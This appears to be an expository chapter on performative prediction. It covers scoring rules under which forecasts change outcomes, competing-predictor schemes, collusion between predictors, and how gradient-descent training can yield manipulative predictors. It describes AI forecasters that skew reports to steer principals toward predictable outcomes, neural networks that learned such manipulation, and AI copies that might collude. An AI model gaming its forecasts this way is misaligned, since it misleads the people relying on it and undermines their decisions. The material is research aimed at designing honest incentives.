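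For a single probability and a strictly proper score, a prediction is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. If the true probability is held at f(p), the best report is f(p), so p is best only if p = f(p).

The right standard depends on what the loss is for. If it measures money the bank will lose, the bank should want the optimal model. But a principal who uses a scoring rule only to get an honest forecast wants the fixed point, while an expert who maximises the score will aim for the optimum. Oesterheld and colleagues adopt the principal's standard and ask which scoring rules make the optimum a fixed point.

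### Why a small lie always pays

In the running example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the expected quadratic loss is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p².

The expected loss is lowest at p = 0, although the event then has probability 0.2. Moving the report from the correct 1/3 to 0 adds 0.04 to the loss for inaccuracy but cuts the loss due to the event's uncertainty from 0.222 to 0.16.

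The same trade-off exists under any smooth proper score. As before, let G(q) be an honest expert's expected score at belief q. If the expert raises the report p slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p).

The first term rewards moving the forecast towards the truth, and it is zero at a fixed point. The second rewards making the outcome easier to predict, or more favourable under the payment formula. At a fixed point, the second term is zero only if the forecast has no influence there (f′ = 0) or the fixed point is at the minimum of G (G′ = 0). Otherwise, a small misreport in the right direction raises the expected score.

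Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point. They also show that for every strictly proper score and every point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function whose only fixed point is that point but under which a different report scores higher.

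A principal could move the bottom of G to the fixed point by adding a bonus. In the running example, a bonus of 1/3 when the event happens makes 1/3 the best report. But the principal would need to know the fixed point already to set the right bonus.

Chan considers fining experts who misreport. An auditor catches a false forecast with a probability that grows with the size of the lie. Chan counts a report as honest if it matches the probability before the forecast had any influence. The running example fits one of Chan's two models, in which the true probability drifts towards the forecast: it gives 40 per cent weight to the forecast and 60 per cent to an original probability of 1/3. If the expected fine is k(p − 1/3)², the best report is

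1/3 − 1/(3 + 15k).

The expert reports 27.8 per cent with k = 1 and 32.7 per cent with k = 10. No finite fine eliminates the gap, because as the lie gets smaller, the expected fine shrinks with the square of its size, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to it.

Paying a flat salary and keeping the audit does work, because the forecast then affects the forecaster's income only through the fine. But the auditor must be able to tell how far the report was from the original probability, and Chan does not see how to fine an algorithm. The report Chan considers honest can also differ from a fixed point. In the election where a near-certain forecast keeps supporters at home, Chan's honest report is 80 per cent, which would cut the favourite's chance to 69 per cent.

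### How large the lie can be

The rate of change above also limits the error. Let L be the steepest slope of f in either direction. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an optimal report satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

Under the quadratic score, the ratio on the right is the distance of the report from 1/2, so the error is at most L/2. In the running example, L = 0.4, so the error is at most 20 percentage points, and the expert's report of zero is wrong by exactly that much. Under the log score, the ratio never exceeds about 0.224, which limits the error in the same example to about 9 points.

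If L is below 1, dividing the error bound by 1 − L gives a bound on the distance from the fixed point, though this bound becomes useless as L approaches 1. For example, the only fixed point of f(p) = 0.02 + 0.95p is 40 per cent, but the expert gets the best expected quadratic score by reporting zero, which gives the event a 2 per cent chance. A principal who checked only the forecast's accuracy would see an error of just 2 points, even though the report has moved the event's probability 38 points away from the fixed point.

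The error depends on G′/G″, so a principal can shrink it by choosing a G whose slope is always small compared with its curvature. For an exponential curve, G(p) = eᴷᵖ, this ratio is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. Oesterheld and colleagues use such curves to prove that for yes-or-no events with a known limit on L, some scoring rule brings the optimal report as close to the truth as the principal likes. If L is below 1, the report also comes equally close to the fixed point.

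The table compares the rules in the running example. The last column compares how much a small error lowers the expert's score when the true probability is 75 per cent and when it is 25 per cent.

| Scoring rule | Best report | True probability | Cost of a small error at 75%, relative to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0% | 20% | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 18.4% | 27.4% | 1 |
| Exponential, K = 10 | 40% | 36% | 148 |
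| Exponential, K = 40 | 35% | 34% | 485 million |

The exponential rules make the expert overstate the probability slightly, because G now rises throughout and the expert would like the event to happen. The last column shows the same drawback that exponential rules have in decision markets. An AI system trained this way might predict well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with an equally good guarantee has this drawback. To keep the error small for every f up to the limit, the slope of G has to grow by some minimum proportion with each small step away from its lowest point, which is exponential growth.

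Honesty also does not determine which of several fixed points the expert will choose. Because G is convex, the expert's best fixed point is always the highest or the lowest, so in the bank-run example no strictly proper score makes the 60 per cent forecast the best of the three. With a large K, an exponential rule leads the newspaper's AI to a forecast close to 90 per cent, the panic. The mirror-image rule, which falls as p rises, leads it to about 10 per cent. A principal who knows whether the high or low fixed point is better can choose between these rules, but the expert is then accurate partly because the principal has given it a stake in the outcome.

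### Three outcomes

The exponential rule has no equivalent for three or more outcomes. Suppose candidate A has a 50 per cent chance of winning an election, and B and C have 25 per cent each. More of A's supporters vote when the forecast shows one rival ahead of the other. Each percentage point that the forecast shifts from C to B adds 0.4 points to A's actual chance, while B's and C's actual chances stay equal.

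The only fixed point is 50, 25 and 25 percent for A, B and C. Under the quadratic score, the expert's best report is about 52, 30 and 18, which makes the true chances 52, 24 and 24. The expert tells the truth about A but lies about B and C because the lie makes A's victory more predictable. A rule that depended exponentially on A's probability alone would give the expert a strict incentive to report A's chances truthfully, but it would not penalise the lie about B and C.

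Other rules can penalize that particular lie, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that none can penalize all such lies enough. With three outcomes, a forecast is a point in a triangle, and the graph of G is a bowl above it. An honest expert expects the same score everywhere along a contour of the bowl. If moving the report along a contour moves the true probabilities uphill, the expert gains in proportion to the bowl's slope and loses in proportion to its curvature along the contour. The slope divided by this curvature is the radius of the contour's bend, so keeping errors small would require every contour to bend tightly everywhere.

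No convex bowl has that property. If we draw a circle in the middle of the triangle, the contour through the point on the circle where G is highest encloses the circle and touches it, so at that point the contour bends no more tightly than the circle. A reaction function that uses this gently curved part of the contour will make the scoring rule fail.

The proof shows only that, when L is small, no rule can guarantee an error below about 0.013 × L, measured as distance in the triangle. The quadratic score guarantees an error of at most 0.82 × L, so a much better rule could exist.

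Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated how inaccurate optimal reports would be under simple reaction functions. For yes-or-no events and straight-line reactions with slopes between 0 and 1, the quadratic score's error bound is tight up to a slope of 0.5, where the worst error is 25 percentage points. Steeper reactions produce smaller errors because the true probability then stays close to almost any forecast.

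For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear reactions and dropped 52 because the calculation took more than two minutes. In the rest, the average distance between the optimal report and the truth was 0.10, about the same as wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. The error correlated somewhat more with the position of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the reaction (0.31), and it tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from an even spread. These results show that large errors are not rare for random linear reactions, but they don't show how strongly real people respond to forecasts.

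### Conditioning on the response

Some reactions make every possible forecast incorrect, as in the epidemic example from Boeken and colleagues. The expert can still minimise the quadratic loss by announcing exactly 50 per cent, the highest forecast that does not trigger distancing, and an outbreak is then certain.

The conditional forecast, "many infections without distancing, few with it", avoids this. Boeken and colleagues work out when such a fix must succeed. In their causal graph, the forecast affects distancing, which affects infections. If conditioning on distancing blocks every connection between forecast and infections, the forecast doesn't change the relationship it describes, and a correct answer always exists. If any connection remains open, some world that fits the graph has no correct answer. For example, people might read the forecast and stay at home without being told to.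 They could then respond to any forecast by making it false, whatever the government does.

The theorem describes what the graph alone can guarantee. A particular world with an open connection may still have a correct forecast, and by the 1954 argument it will have one if the reaction is continuous. Hidden causes can also leave a connection open. If the government imposes distancing partly because of private reports from hospitals, its decision reveals something about the epidemic, and how much it reveals may depend on the forecast the government received. A decision maker's private information causes the same problem in decision markets.

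Even when conditioning blocks every connection, ordinary scores can fail, and more badly than in the decision markets of 2010. In those markets, the expert lied about the action that nobody would take. Boeken and colleagues construct a case in which the expert also lies about the action that the government does take. In epidemic terms, the chance of an outbreak is 50 per cent without distancing and 25 per cent with it. The government perversely imposes distancing only if the forecast is at most 40 per cent without it and at least 40 per cent with it. If the expert reports honestly, the government does not impose distancing, and the expert's expected quadratic loss is 0.25. If the expert falsely reports 40 per cent for both, the government imposes distancing, and the expected loss falls to 0.21.

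Random choice alone does not make honesty the best strategy. If the government tosses a fair coin a third of the time and otherwise follows its strange rule, honesty has an expected loss of 0.240, while the double lie has a lower expected loss of 0.218. Boeken and colleagues prove that practically no ordinary score works for every way in which a forecast might lead to an action. This impossibility applies to a principal who doesn't know how people will respond. A principal who commits to a sensible decision rule has better options, including the utility-based payments described earlier.

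### Paying only for accuracy

Oesterheld and colleagues' work began as a forum post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. One reader accepted the result for proper scores but expected that some "skill-free" scoring rule could produce honest predictions. Boeken and colleagues later found a payment that rewards accuracy and does not depend on how predictable the outcome is.

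The expected quadratic loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the true probability once the forecast is out. The first term is the *divergence* between forecast and truth, which is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. An expert penalized only for the divergence would therefore report a fixed point whenever one existed. In the running example, the divergence is (0.6p − 0.2)², which is zero only at p = 1/3. Only the second term can give the expert a reason to report something other than a fixed point, because the expert can now change it through the forecast.

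The principal doesn't know q, so it has to use observed outcomes to estimate the divergence. The estimate only needs to be unbiased, or right on average, since the expert cares about the expected payment. A single observation can't provide an unbiased estimate, because the expected value of any payment based on one yes-or-no outcome is linear in q, and the divergence contains q².

Two independent outcomes under the same forecast are sufficient. Call them y₁ and y₂, each 1 or 0, and charge the expert

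(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

Because the outcomes are independent, the expected value of this product is (p − q) × (p − q), the divergence. An expert who reports 1/3 pays 4/9 if the event happens both times and 1/9 if it happens neither time, and receives 2/9 if it happens once. If the true probability is 1/3, these payments average to zero. Boeken and colleagues give the general formula for any larger number of outcomes, and a similar one for numerical outcomes such as temperatures. Observing more outcomes makes the payment vary less but doesn't change the incentive.

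The second observation can be hard to get. A bank that gives the same default forecast to hundreds of similar borrowers has plenty of observations, but an election or a particular country's epidemic happens only once. Rerunning the event later doesn't help if circumstances have changed, and issuing a new forecast would change the probability that the principal is trying to measure.

Using two regions that heard the same forecast may not help much either, because a new variant of the virus would affect both. If the two outcomes have a correlation of c, the expected payment becomes

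(p − q)² + c × q(1 − q),

and a fraction c of the old incentive returns. With c = 0.25, the best report in the running example is 28 per cent, when the truth is 31. With perfect correlation the second outcome adds nothing, and the payment is the ordinary quadratic loss again.

For conditional forecasts, the principal needs at least two outcomes for each action it scores. Dividing by the probability of the action, as in the decision markets of 2011, requires only one outcome, but the principal must know that probability, and the forecast must not affect the outcome except through the action. The divergence requires neither, provided that some correct forecast exists, so it also works for a single published number.

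The divergence gives experts no incentive to be truthful about actions that nobody takes. Suppose an outbreak has a 90 per cent chance without distancing and a 40 per cent chance with it, and the government picks whichever option has the lower forecast. An expert who reports 90 per cent without distancing and 95 per cent with it talks the government out of distancing, and has an expected payment of zero, the same as an honest expert. An ordinary quadratic score would have rewarded that lie, because the near-certain outbreak is easier to predict. The divergence removes the reward but gives the expert no reason to avoid the lie. In the bank run, the expected payment is also zero at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, so the expert has no reason to choose the calm forecast over the panic.

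## Making predictors compete, from 2023

Boeken and colleagues' payment for accuracy needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast. In 2023 the economist Rubi Hudson proposed a payment that needs only one outcome but at least two predictors. Each predictor gives a forecast for every action, and the principal pays each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Hudson wanted to let a principal use the max rule with a symmetric score, which Othman and Sandholm had proved impossible with a single expert. Hudson developed the idea in *Joint Scoring Rules* in December 2024 and published a revised version in 2025.

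Kilgour and Gerchak had already proposed the formula in 2004, in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. It pays each forecaster relative to the average payment of the others. Their forecasters predicted an event and gave no advice on a decision. Hudson showed what the formula does when the forecasts determine an action.

Suppose there are two predictors and the principal uses the quadratic score. If the action taken has a true success probability of q, a predictor that reports p while its rival reports r expects to earn

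(r − q)² − (p − q)².

This is a market trader's expected profit, with the rival's forecast in place of the old price. A more predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so two accurate predictors expect to earn zero whatever the principal does.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit whose patients have a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. A single predictor would do best to claim that extra care raises the chance of death above 90 per cent. The unit would then withhold the care, and the predictor's expected quadratic loss would be 0.09 instead of 0.16. Two competing predictors would gain nothing from making the outcome more predictable.

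### Why only the truth about the best action survives

The principal needs a way to choose an action when predictors disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, it judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives for it, and takes the action whose forecast is best. The 2024 version calls such a principal "optimistic".

Take the earlier example, in which A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. The predictors could report as follows.

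| First predictor | Second predictor | Action taken | First expects | Second expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| Reports 0.2 for A | Honest | A | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reports 0.2 for A | Reports 0.2 for A | B | 0 | 0 |
| Reports 0.6 for B | Honest | B | −0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| Reports 0.6 for B | Reports 0.6 for B | B | 0 | 0 |

If only one predictor understates A, it loses 0.09 without changing the decision, because the principal relies on its rival's report of 0.5. If both understate A, the principal chooses B and neither loses, but either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A. If both exaggerate B, either could gain 0.1225 by telling the truth about B, because the rival's exaggeration would still lead the principal to choose B.

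The general proof is about equilibria, which are sets of reports where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. It assumes all the predictors know the true probabilities.

1. **In equilibrium every predictor expects exactly zero.** An honest predictor never expects less than zero, because no rival's forecast can have a higher expected score than the truth. Any predictor that expected less would therefore switch to honesty. The payments always add up to zero, so if nobody expects less than zero, nobody expects more.
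2. **No forecast makes any action look better than the best action really is.** If one did, the principal would take an action that some predictor had exaggerated. Another predictor could report the truth about that action without changing the decision. It would then outscore the exaggerator and expect more than zero, which the first step rules out.
3. **No predictor understates the best action.** If one did, another could report the truth about it. Since no other action looks better, the principal would take the best action, and the truthful predictor would again expect more than zero.

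So in every equilibrium the predictors accurately report the outcomes of the best action, and the principal takes it. They have a strict incentive to reveal that action's whole distribution of outcomes, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer's rules for a single expert can give a strict incentive to reveal only its expected utility. The proof also works for principals who don't maximise expected utility. The sports league that wanted close matches could get reliable advice from two competing predictors, though not from one expert.

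The predictors may still misreport the actions that the principal rejects, but only within limits. Suppose B's true chance is 0.4 and one predictor reports 0.1. Its rival could report slightly more than 0.5 for B, and the principal would then take B. The rival would lose about 0.01 for its own exaggeration and gain 0.09 from the other's error. In equilibrium, forecasts for B must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.5.

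The limit is looser for worse actions and depends on the score. If B's true chance is 25 per cent, the quadratic score allows even a forecast of zero, while the log score rules out anything below about 8 per cent.

Caspar Oesterheld suggested a simpler way to use two predictors. One recommends an action and receives a share of the resulting utility. The other forecasts the result of the recommended action and is scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule. The method works even if the predictors have different information, but the principal has to measure its utility afterward. In Hudson's scheme, the principal only has to decide which forecast it prefers.

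### When the forecasts conflict

An optimistic principal may find its rule hard to follow. If one predictor gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of dying under some treatment and another says 95 per cent, the doctor must ignore the warning under this rule. In theory, predictors never disagree like this in equilibrium, but their incentives depend on what they expect the principal to do if they disagree.

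A cautious principal who relied on the less favourable forecast would lose the guarantee. In the example with A and B, one predictor could make the principal choose B by reporting 0.2 for A. That predictor would lose nothing, and its honest rival could not correct the decision.

Averaging the forecasts is a more natural compromise, and Hudson proves it works for two predictors if the principal's preferences satisfy a standard condition that all expected-utility maximisers meet. With three predictors, averaging can fail. Suppose A's true chance is 0.8 and B's is 0.6, but all three predictors report 0 for A and the truth about B. The principal chooses B. Even if one predictor changed its reports to 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages would be 0.33 and 0.4, and the principal would still choose B. So no predictor can gain from the others' error about A, and the error can persist. With only two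 predictors, either could report 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, get A chosen and gain 0.64.

Another solution for larger groups is to pick one predictor at random and follow its forecasts. A predictor that is the only one reporting honestly then always has some chance of determining the decision.

A principal who wants strictly honest forecasts for every action could promise to take an action the predictors disagree about whenever there is one. The outcome would then test any lie that a rival did not share. If all the predictors know the truth, they agree on everything in equilibrium and the principal takes the best action. But if one predictor put B's chance at 0.25 and the other at 0.26, the principal would have to take B, however bad it was.

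### Only zero-sum payments work

Hudson also proves a converse. Any symmetric payment that can produce these incentives for every consistent set of preferences a principal might have must be a strictly proper score minus the average of the other predictors' scores, plus an optional amount that depends only on their forecasts. Hudson concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

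The restriction to symmetric payments matters, because a bonus for success works even with a single expert.

### Searching a long list of actions

Conditional forecasts remove a predictor's influence only if the actions are specific enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A predictor could forecast that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant, and so lead them to order something cheap there. Listing every dish at every restaurant prevents this but makes the list very long.

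The principal can search such a list by repeatedly halving it. In each round, the predictors forecast what will happen if the principal chooses from each half, and the principal keeps the better half. Predictors who look ahead know that the search will end at the best action in whichever half the principal keeps, so they forecast the outcome of each half's best action. They also expect to earn zero in every later round, so they have no reason to steer the search. Searching a million actions this way takes 20 comparisons.

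A capable predictor can reduce the number of comparisons to one. The principal first asks it which action the search will select, and scores that forecast with an ordinary scoring rule. The principal then compares the named action with all the others as a group. Only the best action would win this comparison, so naming it guarantees a correct forecast.

### Random choice without the worst actions

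The random decision rules of 2011 require a principal to give every action some chance of being chosen, including disastrous ones. Hudson proves that a principal with competing predictors can randomise over only the acceptable actions and still get strictly honest forecasts for each of them.

Suppose three actions have success chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.05. The principal takes the best one 98 per cent of the time and the next best 2 per cent of the time, but never takes an action whose reported chance is below 0.5. If both predictors hid the second action by reporting 0.1 for it, either could report 0.7 instead. The action would regain its 2 per cent chance of being taken, and the truthful predictor would earn 0.36 whenever the principal took it. If only one predictor lied, an optimistic principal would use the other's higher forecast.

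Unlike in the 2011 scheme, the principal doesn't have to divide the payments by the probabilities of the actions. In equilibrium, every predictor expects to earn zero whichever action is taken, so none gains by changing the odds between actions. A board that promises to follow the forecasts "in most cases" could therefore use this scheme without knowing exactly how often it follows them.

The proof requires an optimistic principal who chooses actions by a random rule that meets three conditions. Improving the forecast for an action must never rule that action out, and worsening it must never rule out a different action. Changing the forecast for an action that stays ruled out must not affect the other actions' chances of being chosen.

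### One published forecast

Competition can also help when there are no separate actions to condition on. One predictor's forecast is published, and a second predictor sees it and submits a sealed forecast of its own. If the published forecast is p, the true probability becomes f(p), and the second predictor does best by reporting exactly that. The first predictor's expected payment is then

−(p − f(p))².

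Boeken and colleagues estimate the same divergence from repeated outcomes, but here a single outcome is enough. As with their payment, the first predictor does best by publishing a fixed point but has no reason to prefer one fixed point to another.

### Training networks to compete

Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A separate network with random settings determined the true probability of each outcome. The principal had a randomly generated utility function and chose actions at random, with higher probability for those with higher forecast utility.

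Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that reduces its loss. Hudson let this calculation include the effect of each forecast on the principal's choice, which gave the networks a direct way to learn manipulation. Hudson then compared three kinds of training under the log score:

- A network trained alone on its own score.
- A network trained against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts.
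- A network that produced two slightly different forecasts, because a technique called dropout switched off random parts of it. Hudson trained each forecast against the other.

The network trained alone became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, because its predictions steered the principal towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off. Under either kind of competition, the principal's utility and the accuracy across all actions both kept rising. The differences from the network trained alone were statistically significant.

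Manipulation worsened as training went on. When the network forecast an action badly, it had an incentive to make the principal avoid that action. It also had an incentive not to correct the forecast if the correction would make the action more attractive.

The frozen copy's success follows almost directly from the formula. Identical forecasts always get the same score, so the network receives zero reward for every action and cannot gain by changing the principal's choice. The dropout version is a harder test because its two forecasts differ.

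In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Training against a frozen copy removed the behaviour about as well as leaving the predictions' effect on the principal's choice out of the calculation. The dropout version removed it faster and led to higher accuracy and utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over leaving out the effect, but not over the frozen copy.

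Hudson suspects that the small disagreements helped. When two forecasts for an action differ, the more accurate one scores higher if the principal takes that action, so training pushes the principal towards actions whose forecasts have errors to correct.

The results changed little when Hudson used the quadratic score, averaged the forecasts, added more predictors or trained the networks on historical data first. They also held when the principal chose only among actions with above-median expected utility. But the main experiments gave every action some chance of being taken, so they did not test the theorem about a principal who always takes the best action. The artificial world was also far simpler than the settings of real decisions.

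### Why competing traders could still manipulate

Othman and Sandholm's decision markets also had several competing traders. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) presents the market formula alongside Kilgour and Gerchak's, and both subtract someone else's score. Yet traders in Othman and Sandholm's markets could profit by manipulating the decision.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the trader pays the score of the old price for B, which stays at 0.2 although B's true chance is 0.75. The trader can profit from that error only if the principal takes B. In Hudson's scheme, a predictor instead pays the score of another predictor, which also knows B's true chance and would lose money by reporting 0.2.

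It also matters whether predictors report in sequence or simultaneously. In a decision market, the closing price alone determines the decision, so the last trader can replace an honest forecast for A with a false one. Hudson's predictors report simultaneously, and an optimistic principal acts on the honest forecast for A even if the other predictor understates it.

A market sponsor also subsidises the traders, so even as a group they prefer actions whose opening prices are badly wrong. Hudson's predictors receive no such subsidy. Human experts would want a fee to enter a contest with an expected payment of zero, but a fixed fee would not affect their reports.

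### Predictors with different information

The proof relies heavily on all predictors knowing the same truth. Suppose one predictor knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both A and B, while its rival knows that the chances are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The principal averages the forecasts. If the informed predictor is honest, the averages are 0.5 and 0.375, the principal takes A, and the predictor earns nothing. If it instead tells the lie from the single-expert example and reports 0.2 for A, that average falls to 0.35 and the principal takes B. The informed predictor then expects to earn 0.0625 because its rival knows nothing about B.

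An optimistic principal can choose the wrong action even when both predictors report honestly. If one predictor mistakenly puts B's chance at 0.55, the principal takes B. The other predictor expects to earn 0.09 from the mistake and could prevent it only by exaggerating A's chance. Small errors cause the principal only small losses, but a mistaken forecast is more likely to be the highest when there are many actions.

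Selection also complicates honest reporting when predictors have private information, because the principal's choice of action reveals something about what the others reported. Each predictor then has a reason to forecast the outcome given that the principal chose the action. Conditional prices in futarchy have the same problem. Hudson looked for a payment that would handle private information and came to doubt that one exists. Having predictors report publicly over several rounds might still help by bringing them to agree, but nobody has ruled out that they would mislead each other in the early rounds.

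Two copies of one AI system would share the same information, but each might reason that the other will give the same report. Any report, true or false, would then have an expected score of zero, so the copies would have no incentive to lie or to be honest. The scheme works only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed.

### Collusion

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, Edwards (2024) studies the same payment for randomly paired forecasters who cannot affect the event. The two payments always sum to zero, so a pair cannot increase its total by coordinating. Two forecasters with the same belief lose nothing by agreeing on a lie, but either would gain by breaking the agreement. In the example with A and B, a predictor gains 0.09 by telling the truth about A when its rival reports 0.2.

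Larger groups are more vulnerable to collusion. Chun and Shachter prove that under a payment of this kind, a coalition of some but not all forecasters can make a guaranteed profit if its members disagree. Suppose one of three forecasters believes an event has a probability of 0.2 and another believes it is 0.8. If both report 0.5 instead, their quadratic scores add up to −0.5 rather than −0.68, whether or not the event happens. Under Hudson's formula, this raises their combined payment by 0.09 at the third forecaster's expense.

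*Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020) points out that organisers often have forecasters deliberate in small groups before reporting, which gives them an opportunity to collude. Using only two predictors avoids this problem, because a coalition would include both of them and could not profit from anyone else's losses.

Two predictors can still collude if they care about something besides their payments. Suppose each values the choice of B at 0.1, apart from any payment. They agree to report 0.2 for A, and the principal chooses B. Telling the truth would earn either of them 0.09 but lose the 0.1, so neither has a reason to break the agreement. The principal could change this by doubling the payments, but only if it knew roughly how much the predictors cared about B.

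Competition can also give predictors a motive for sabotage if they can influence the outcome by means other than their predictions. If every rival is sure that a candidate will win an election, a predictor could forecast defeat and bribe the candidate to withdraw. Under the quadratic score, it would earn 1, the largest possible payment, because its rivals would all be completely wrong.

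## Predictors trained by gradient descent, 2020 to 2026

The expert in the theorems compares every possible report, allows for the reaction each would cause, and picks the one with the highest expected score. Gradient descent adjusts a network in small steps without making this comparison, and the result depends on what the calculation of each step holds fixed.

In Hudson's experiments, that calculation included each forecast's effect on the principal's choice. Ordinary training leaves this effect out.

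### What the calculation holds fixed

Take the running example, where the event has probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p once people have read the forecast p. A system announces p, people react, and someone records the outcome y as 1 or 0. Ordinary training treats y as a given number. The quadratic loss (p − y)² then has slope 2(p − y), and since y is f(p) on average, the average slope is

2(p − f(p)) = 1.2p − 0.4.

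This slope is zero at the fixed point, p = 1/3, positive above it and negative below it, so training moves the report toward 1/3 from either side. If each step moves the report by a tenth of the slope, a report of 0.5 falls to 0.48 and then to about 0.462, with every step removing 12 per cent of the remaining distance to 1/3.

Now suppose the developer has a formula for the public's reaction and lets the calculation run through it. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.2p², as before, with slope 0.4p. That is positive for every report above zero, so training drives the report down to 0. The two slopes differ by

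0.4p − (1.2p − 0.4) = 0.4 × (1 − 2p).

The factor 0.4 is the strength of the reaction, and 1 − 2p is how much more the predictor loses if the event happens than if it doesn't. At the honest report of 1/3, this extra term is about 0.13. It pushes the report down because a lower report makes the event less likely, and at 1/3 the predictor loses less when the event doesn't happen.

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, studies the first kind of training in general. A stop-gradient makes training treat a quantity as constant when calculating gradients, and using recorded outcomes has the same effect automatically. Under a strictly proper score, such training can settle only at a fixed point, unless it gets stuck at a report of 0 or 1. It reaches a fixed point from nearby if the slope of f there is below 1 and the steps are small. In the bank run, it would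 settle at 10 per cent if it started below 60 per cent and at 90 per cent if it started above.

Small steps also help where full revision fails. In the commodity market, full revisions starting from 110 swung further from the correct forecast of 100 each time. Moving only a tenth of the way towards the latest price each time gives forecasts of 107.5, then about 105.6, and they converge on 100.

Hudson's conclusion that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident therefore applies to predictors that maximise their score. But training on recorded outcomes tends to make reports more honest even if nobody designs a special incentive.

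Trial-and-error methods bring the extra term back. In a policy-gradient method, the system varies its reports at random and makes the ones that scored well more likely. Each report is scored on an outcome it helped cause, so on average a report of 0.1 does better than a report of 1/3, and the system drifts towards 0. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the score for each possible report and favours the highest, also drifts towards 0. Armstrong's simulated oracle, which tried 101 numbers and found the hack, learned in much the same way. Developers often train language models with both kinds of method, first to predict existing text and then by reinforcement learning on people's ratings.

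Score maximisers can also come close to the fixed point if each has little influence. Treutlein and Hudson consider a market whose published forecast is an average of the traders' reports. In the running example, with the quadratic score and equal weights, two traders would each report 0.25 in equilibrium, and ten would each report about 0.32.

Even when training treats outcomes as given, however, a network can keep a wrong forecast for an action that is never taken. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, but an untrained network starts with a forecast of 0.2 for A and a higher one for B. A principal who follows the max rule takes B, and keeps taking it after the network learns that B's chance is 0.25. The network never gets an outcome that would correct its forecast for A, even though training gives it no incentive to mislead.

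### Four routes to manipulation

If nobody runs the calculation through the world's reaction, how could a trained predictor become manipulative? Hudson lists four routes.

- **Learned search.** A network might come to work by considering several candidate forecasts and giving the one with the best expected score. It would then behave like the theorems' expert, even if the training that produced it treated every outcome as given.
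- **Selection among models.** Developers may keep the versions that perform best after release, and customers may buy from the firm with the best record. Either can favour a model whose forecasts make events easier to predict.
- **Generalisation from historical data.** A model trained on the past has never influenced its own outcomes. Its training does not determine what it will do once it can.
- **Other training methods.** Developers may build powerful models by some process other than gradient updates.

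Selecting the network with the lowest loss can favor a less accurate one. Suppose an honest version of a network reports 1/3 in the running example and another version reports 0.25. A developer releases each in its own city and compares their losses. The honest version has an expected loss of 0.222. The other reports 0.25 when the true probability in its city is 0.3, but its expected loss is only 0.2125, so the developer keeps it. If the developer had tested both on records from the honest version's city, the expected losses would have been 0.222 and 0.229, and the developer would have kept the honest version.

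### Experiments on selection

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether selection has this effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. A present incentive that the learner doesn't respond to is "hidden".

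In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. The learner can therefore accept a loss now in return for an easier task later.

The study compared plain gradient descent with population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, population-based training replaces the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies from the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost never used the trick. Learners in large populations often did, although the loss function was the same.

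The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediate reward than cooperating, but a learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set the learners to maximize only immediate reward. Cooperation therefore counts as a failure here, because it shows that a learner is giving up immediate reward for later reward. Plain learners defected, but many cooperated under population-based training, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of selection.

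That result needs explaining, because a short interval should, if anything, make selection more short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperation because a learner's consecutive actions are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it receives the benefit of that earlier cooperation just as selection happens. Two further experiments separated this effect from long-term planning. The first replaced population-based selection with a method that maximised total reward over each interval, and learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. The second used Q-learning, which has no outer round of selection, yet in three of five runs the learner cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its estimate of the value of cooperating came mostly from steps that followed cooperation, and its estimate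 for defecting came mostly from steps that followed defection.

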